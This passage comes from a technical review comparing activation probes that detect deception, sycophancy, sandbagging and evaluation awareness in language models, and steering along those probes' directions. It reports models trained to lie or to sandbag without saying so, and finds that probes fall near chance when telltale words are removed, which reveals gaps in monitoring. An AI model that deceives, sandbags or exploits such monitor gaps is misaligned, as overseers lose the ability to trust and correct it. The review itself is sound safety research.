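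They tested two probes that read one token and two that read many. The simplest averages the scores of logistic regressions on the last token, one per layer. The most complex is a small transformer that reads across both tokens and layers. On the larger models, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. There, the two many-token probes scored 0.98, compared with 0.94 for a small neural network on the last token and 0.89 for the logistic regressions.

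The added question probably explains why one token was usually enough. To answer it, the model has to gather the relevant evidence from the whole transcript, and some of that evidence ends up in the activation of the answer. The last token did badly in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, which added no such question.

The wording of the question mattered most for small models. Changing it shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. On the 2B model, a better question could therefore improve detection more than a more complex probe would.

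The many-token probes' lead also depended on the kind of falsehood. They consistently did better in a test where the model gave an answer it didn't believe because a hint had pointed to it. In another test, Chinese models gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, and all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the many-token designs because reading more tokens helped in some settings and made little difference in others. The study doesn't include concept vectors, and its many-token probes also combine layers in more elaborate ways, so the number of tokens read isn't the only difference between the probes.

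### All three families on deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio provide the most direct test, because they scored all three families on three concepts, using texts both like and unlike the training data. They compared five probes, which were an attention probe and the last-token and mean-pooled versions of difference-in-means and logistic regression. The table shows the winner in each setting.

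| Test texts | Best probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, like training | Three-way tie | 1.000 |
| Deception, same answer under an honest or a deceptive scenario | Difference-in-means, mean | 0.992 |
| Deception, role-played lies | Logistic regression, mean | 0.706 |
| High stakes, like training | Attention | 0.996 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy, like training | Difference-in-means, last token | 0.976 |
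| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference-in-means, last token | 0.879 |

Every family comes first on at least one test, but several of the wins are too small to be evidence that there is no overall winner. Four of the five probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on the second deception set, which has only 54 examples, so a score near 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.03. On high-stakes texts like those in training, attention beat mean-pooled logistic regression by 0.003. On sycophancy texts like those in training, the top three probes were within 0.002 of each other.

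The clearest reversal, noted earlier, is that averaging works better than using the last token on the high-stakes data but worse on the sycophancy data. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the template used for the sycophancy replies, in which an honest reply differs from a sycophantic one mainly in its last content word. Averaging dilutes that word with the words the replies share. The attention probe scored close to the last-token probes because it could learn to focus on the answer, and in one example it gave the key token 38% of the weight.

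Moving to new texts changed the scores more than the choice of probe family did. Every probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations than on the high-stakes training texts, while the three best probes on the real conversations were within 0.037 of each other. The size of the language model may also matter more than the probe family. On conversations from the same source, McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while Bajwa and Poesio's reached 0.755 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The two studies also used different layers and training data, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

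The choice of layer could have helped difference-in-means. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for each concept based on how well mean-pooled difference-in-means did on the training texts, then used that layer for all five probes. The method's wins on sycophancy may also partly come from detecting whether a reply repeats the user's claim, which is easier than detecting sycophancy. Sycophantic replies repeat the claim, but so do honest replies to users who are right. Only 29% of the negative training examples are honest agreements of this kind, and Bajwa and Poesio didn't test separately whether the probes can tell them from sycophancy.

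## Whether a more accurate probe shows what the model represents

A probe might flag sycophantic replies only because they repeat the user's claim. It can still be useful in a product where most such claims are false, since nearly every reply it flags will be sycophantic. But a researcher learns much less from it about whether the model represents its own sycophancy, because the probe would score just as well if the model represented only the repetition.

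The best type of probe for flagging texts may not be the best for learning about the model. A company that flags texts can use an accurate probe regardless of whether the model or the probe recognises the concept. But a researcher studying the model needs to distinguish the two, because any computation the probe adds could also explain its accuracy.

### Why a more powerful probe can show less

The argument against powerful probes runs as follows:

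1. If a probe detects a concept accurately in new texts, the activations contain enough information to work the concept out.
2. Activations contain a great deal of information about the text, so a powerful probe may be able to work out a concept that the model itself never did.
3. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether the model or the probe did the work.

The more a probe can compute, then, the less its success says about the model.

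The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, illustrates well. Researchers at first needed a non-linear probe to read the colour of each piece from the model's activations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later found that a linear probe works if the labels say whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. If ownership is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and the turn is 1 for black and −1 for white, then a piece is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can multiply two features, but a linear probe can't. The activations held ownership in a simple form, and the non-linear probe converted it into colour.

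The same case shows that simple probes alone can miss a representation the model uses. Editing the board representation that the non-linear probe had found changed the model's moves. The linear probe had failed to find colour, so someone who used only that probe might have concluded that the model had no representation of the board.

The argument applies only in part to attention probes, because the value vector is linear. An attention probe also searches through the text. Suppose one token in a 2,000-token conversation carries strong evidence of a lie and the later activations carry none. An attention probe could find that token, which would show that the model represented the evidence there but not that it carried the evidence forward to its answer. A last-token probe with the same score would show that the information had reached the position from which the model writes its next word.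 The Gemini probes can also multiply features, because they include a small neural network.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, tested whether activations reveal that a chain of reasoning is leading to the right answer. They used linear probes so that the accuracy would reflect the structure of the activations rather than the power of the probe.

### What random labels can rule out

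Defenders of powerful probes reply that researchers can measure how much a probe learns by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed doing this with a control task. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the control task. If a powerful probe predicts the concept accurately but does poorly on the control task, memorisation can't explain its accuracy on the concept.

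Even the two linear families differ in how much they can memorise. Suppose 4,096 words each have an activation of 4,096 numbers, and the activations point in unrelated directions. Logistic regression with almost no penalty could fit a random label for every word. Difference-in-means would get about 84% of the labels right, because the other words' contributions to the averages partly obscure each word's own. If logistic regression were 95% accurate on the real concept and difference-in-means 90%, their selectivities (real accuracy minus random-label accuracy) would be −5 and 6 points. Logistic regression would detect the concept better but give weaker evidence about what the model represents. A stronger penalty would reduce the memorising but also move the fitted direction towards difference-in-means.

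Control tasks are harder to build for whole texts than for words. A probe can memorise a word's random label and reuse it when the word recurs in the test set, but whole texts seldom recur. If every text has its own random label, as in *Reasoning Theater*, all probes score at chance on new texts. A useful control would attach the random labels to something that recurs across texts, such as a topic or a speaker's name.

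A bigger problem is that randomizing the labels breaks their link with every property of the texts at once. Suppose all the high-stakes training texts are about medicine and all the low-stakes ones are about cooking. A probe that detects medicine would have an AUROC of 1 on similar test texts and 0.5 with random labels, so it would pass the control without detecting stakes. To catch this failure, a researcher has to change the topic while keeping the stakes the same, or the reverse.

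### When the words give the behaviour away

Several studies have made changes of this kind, and the probes mostly did badly. When *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 study of probes for malicious requests, removed the most predictive words from the prompts, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. The bag-of-words score on AxBench had already suggested that vocabulary alone can identify many concepts.

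An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the scores still separated the classes, but in the wrong order. Perhaps the edit changed the malicious prompts more than the harmless ones. The result is strong evidence that the probes relied on particular words, but weaker evidence that the activations contained nothing else about intent.

A probe can likewise detect a prompt's format instead of the intended concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined the claim that linear probes can detect when a model recognises a test. Benchmark questions tend to share a structured layout, so the study used a two-by-two set of datasets and rewritten prompts to partly separate layout and genre from whether a prompt was a test. The probes responded overwhelmingly to layout and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

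*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) is the broadest of these studies, covering sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. In experiments on such behaviours, the text often reveals the behaviour directly. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may mention its plan while reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely apply such a filter when they test monitors that read only a model's output, so an unfiltered probe has an unfair advantage over those monitors.

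The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. The probes' AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. The activations may still have held some sign of sandbagging, because a model that underperforms on instruction may do so differently from one that learned to underperform in training, and a probe trained on the first may have the wrong direction for the second.

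All these figures are for linear probes, so they don't show whether the loss differs between probe families. An attention probe could well lose more. Suppose ten tokens in a 100-token text reveal the behaviour and score 5, while the other 90 score 0.5. Mean pooling gives the text 0.95. An attention probe with q·x = 3 for the ten tokens and 0 for the rest gives it 3.6. Without those ten tokens, both probes give it 0.5. However, an attention probe trained on filtered texts might learn to use weaker evidence. Comparing it with a mean-pooled probe trained on the same texts would show whether the loss differs.

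Lie detection is also difficult because researchers need to know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many models trained to lie for research don't clearly believe the opposite of what they say. The researchers therefore built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the chain of thought. They tested two activation probes, along with a classifier based on the model's output probabilities and a language model that read the reasoning.

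When models were prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. The probe that kept the most accuracy was a new kind that uses a follow-up question, much like those Hollinsworth and colleagues added to agent transcripts. The language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its lead came from how the researchers selected the models trained to lie, which favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

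When a probe is used for flagging, its reliance on telltale words is a problem only where those words are missing. A monitor for crude attack requests may therefore lose little by relying on them. But a probe would be most useful when a model deceives without mentioning it, and there a probe that relies on telltale words would miss the deception, as would a monitor that reads the text.

### A better detector with the same steering results

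Another way to test whether the model uses what a probe detects is to act on what the probe detects. Wang and colleagues did this for mathematical reasoning in June 2026. At each sentence where the model's continuation was uncertain, they had the model finish the solution ten times. They labelled the sentence "truth" if all ten answers were right and "fallacy" if all ten were wrong, and they discarded the rest.

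Linear probes trained on the outputs of individual attention heads were about 55% accurate at arbitrary tokens and more than 69% accurate at the ends of sentences. Accuracy reached about 78% with a separate probe for each cluster of activations, an approach based on the theory that different kinds of reasoning encode truth differently. Attention probes raised it to 84%. Some of this accuracy may come from detecting how hard a problem is, because ten right answers out of ten are more likely on an easy problem.

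The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-1.7B solved with and without steering. The first three tests are maths and the last two are programming. The last column shows results from runs that kept the linear probes but steered with difference-in-means.

| Test | No steering | Linear probes | Attention probes | Difference-in-means steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.61 | 82.87 | 82.18 | 81.50 |
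| MATH500 | 69.20 | 74.80 | 75.00 | 72.60 |
| AMC23 | 40.00 | 47.50 | 47.50 | 42.50 |
| HumanEval+ | 65.24 | 67.68 | 68.29 | 65.85 |
| MBPP+ | 50.26 | 54.50 | 53.70 | 52.91 |

The attention probes lead on two tests, trail on two and tie on one. Their lead on MATH500 is one problem out of 500. Their detection accuracy is six points higher, but this did not visibly improve steering.

Wang and colleagues expected this. They use the probes only to choose which attention heads to edit. The vectors they add to those heads are whitened differences between the class averages, calculated without the probes' weights. A better probe could therefore help only by choosing better heads, and this would gain little, since editing 128 heads instead of the top 32 reduced the number of MATH500 problems solved by only about eight.

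A more accurate detector did not find better places to steer, but Wang and colleagues never steered with an attention probe's own value vector, so the results don't show how well that would work. The results also don't show that the attention probes gained the extra six points through their own computation. These probes combined activations from different points in the text, which may have given them access to more of the model's own information.

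The last column is more informative about directions. Steering with difference-in-means scored 1.4 to 5 points lower than steering with whitening on all five tests. Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite for truthfulness, but Wang and colleagues' method also uses the direction to decide how hard to push, and it pushes only activations that look less truthful than the average "truth" example. When they set the average push on wrong reasoning to 1, difference-in-means also pushed right reasoning by 0.394, which risks spoiling correct solutions. Whitening separated right from wrong reasoning better, so it left more of the right reasoning unchanged. A more accurate detector can improve steering when it also decides when to intervene.

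### Why a direction can detect a concept without changing the output

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, October 2026) provides the most direct comparison of fitted directions and averages as tools for changing behaviour. Shafran and Geva computed both kinds of direction from the same training texts, for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Their analysis starts from the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Each concept has a set of associated tokens, which together have probability q. For a small step along a direction, the change in q per unit of step is approximately

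causal capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- **Causal capacity** is the standard deviation of the changes in the logits, weighted by each token's probability. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, because the probabilities then stay the same. It is a property of a direction and has nothing to do with how much a probe can memorise.
- **Responsiveness** is √(q(1 − q)). It is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or almost certain.
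- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the logits and membership of the concept's token set. A negative value means that the step suppresses the concept.

Suppose the concept's tokens have a total probability of 20%, and a direction raises their logits by 1 per unit and leaves other logits unchanged. Causal capacity and responsiveness are both 0.4 and alignment is 1, so their product is 0.16. A step of 0.1 raises the probability to about 21.6%. A direction that raises all logits equally does not change the probability, even if it detects the concept perfectly.

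Difference-in-means directions had 26.4% more causal capacity than logistic regression directions, which had 37.6% more than random ones. The logistic regression directions therefore depended more on parts of the activation that had little effect on the output. This is as expected, because logistic regression uses anything that helps predict the label, as with the negative weight on tone in the earlier example.

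Shafran and Geva then restricted logistic regression to the 128 directions with the greatest average causal capacity. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score, which combines the concept's presence with fluency, rose by 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma. The steering score was often close to that of difference-in-means. A researcher studying how the concept affects the model's output might accept the loss of 3.4 points of accuracy, though a monitor's operator would want to avoid it.

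However, causal capacity is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. Shafran and Geva chose the 128 directions by their effect on the current prediction and the next seven, so they could have excluded a direction that matters only later in a response. They also found that the best direction for promoting a concept varied greatly with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When alignment was low, adding the concept's own vector could make the concept less likely. A direction that fails to steer the model on one set of prompts may therefore still matter on another.

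### Removing the truth directions

Steering shows whether a direction can change the output. Removing it tests whether the model needs it. If v has length 1, the edit is

x − (x·v)v

which sets the activation's score along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, an online report on four model families, treats detecting, steering and removing as three separate uses of a direction, and warns that accuracy in the first doesn't guarantee success in the others.

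Ghosh (2026) carried out such a removal in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. He asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called true 41% to 89% of the false statements that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true". These two results alone don't show that the persona changes the models' answers by changing what they represent as true.

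Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona raised agreement from 5% to 60%, cutting that increase by 13% would still leave agreement at about 53%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its scores correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. He found similar results when the models answered in full sentences. He is confident about the effect in these four model families but less sure of the mechanism.

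A probe can be this accurate even when the feature it reads has little effect on the answer. Suppose the persona changes two features together, and the answer depends only on the second. A probe on the first feature predicts the answer perfectly, but removing that feature doesn't change the answer. The probe's score might likewise track what the scholar would say even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction to produce the answer. The related study *when role playing do models believe what they say* compares two sets of statements that are false today and matched by topic, only one of which the persona should believe. This separates what the persona would endorse from what is true, but only an intervention such as Ghosh's can show whether the answer depends on the direction.

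A model may still use a direction even if removing it doesn't change the answer. For example, if the answer depends on the sum of two copies of the same information, the remaining copy may be enough to produce the same answer.

The result can also depend on how researchers found the direction. In the stakes and tone example, removing the difference-in-means direction deletes the first feature and leaves only tone, which has the same average in both classes, so no linear probe can then beat an AUROC of 0.5. Removing the best detecting direction, (1, −0.8), leaves the class averages 0.62 apart, and a new linear probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.63. Difference-in-means is therefore the better choice for removing the concept here, even though logistic regression finds the better detector. Ghosh's results cover only linear probes, so information about truth in a form they can't detect could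 still have influenced the answers.
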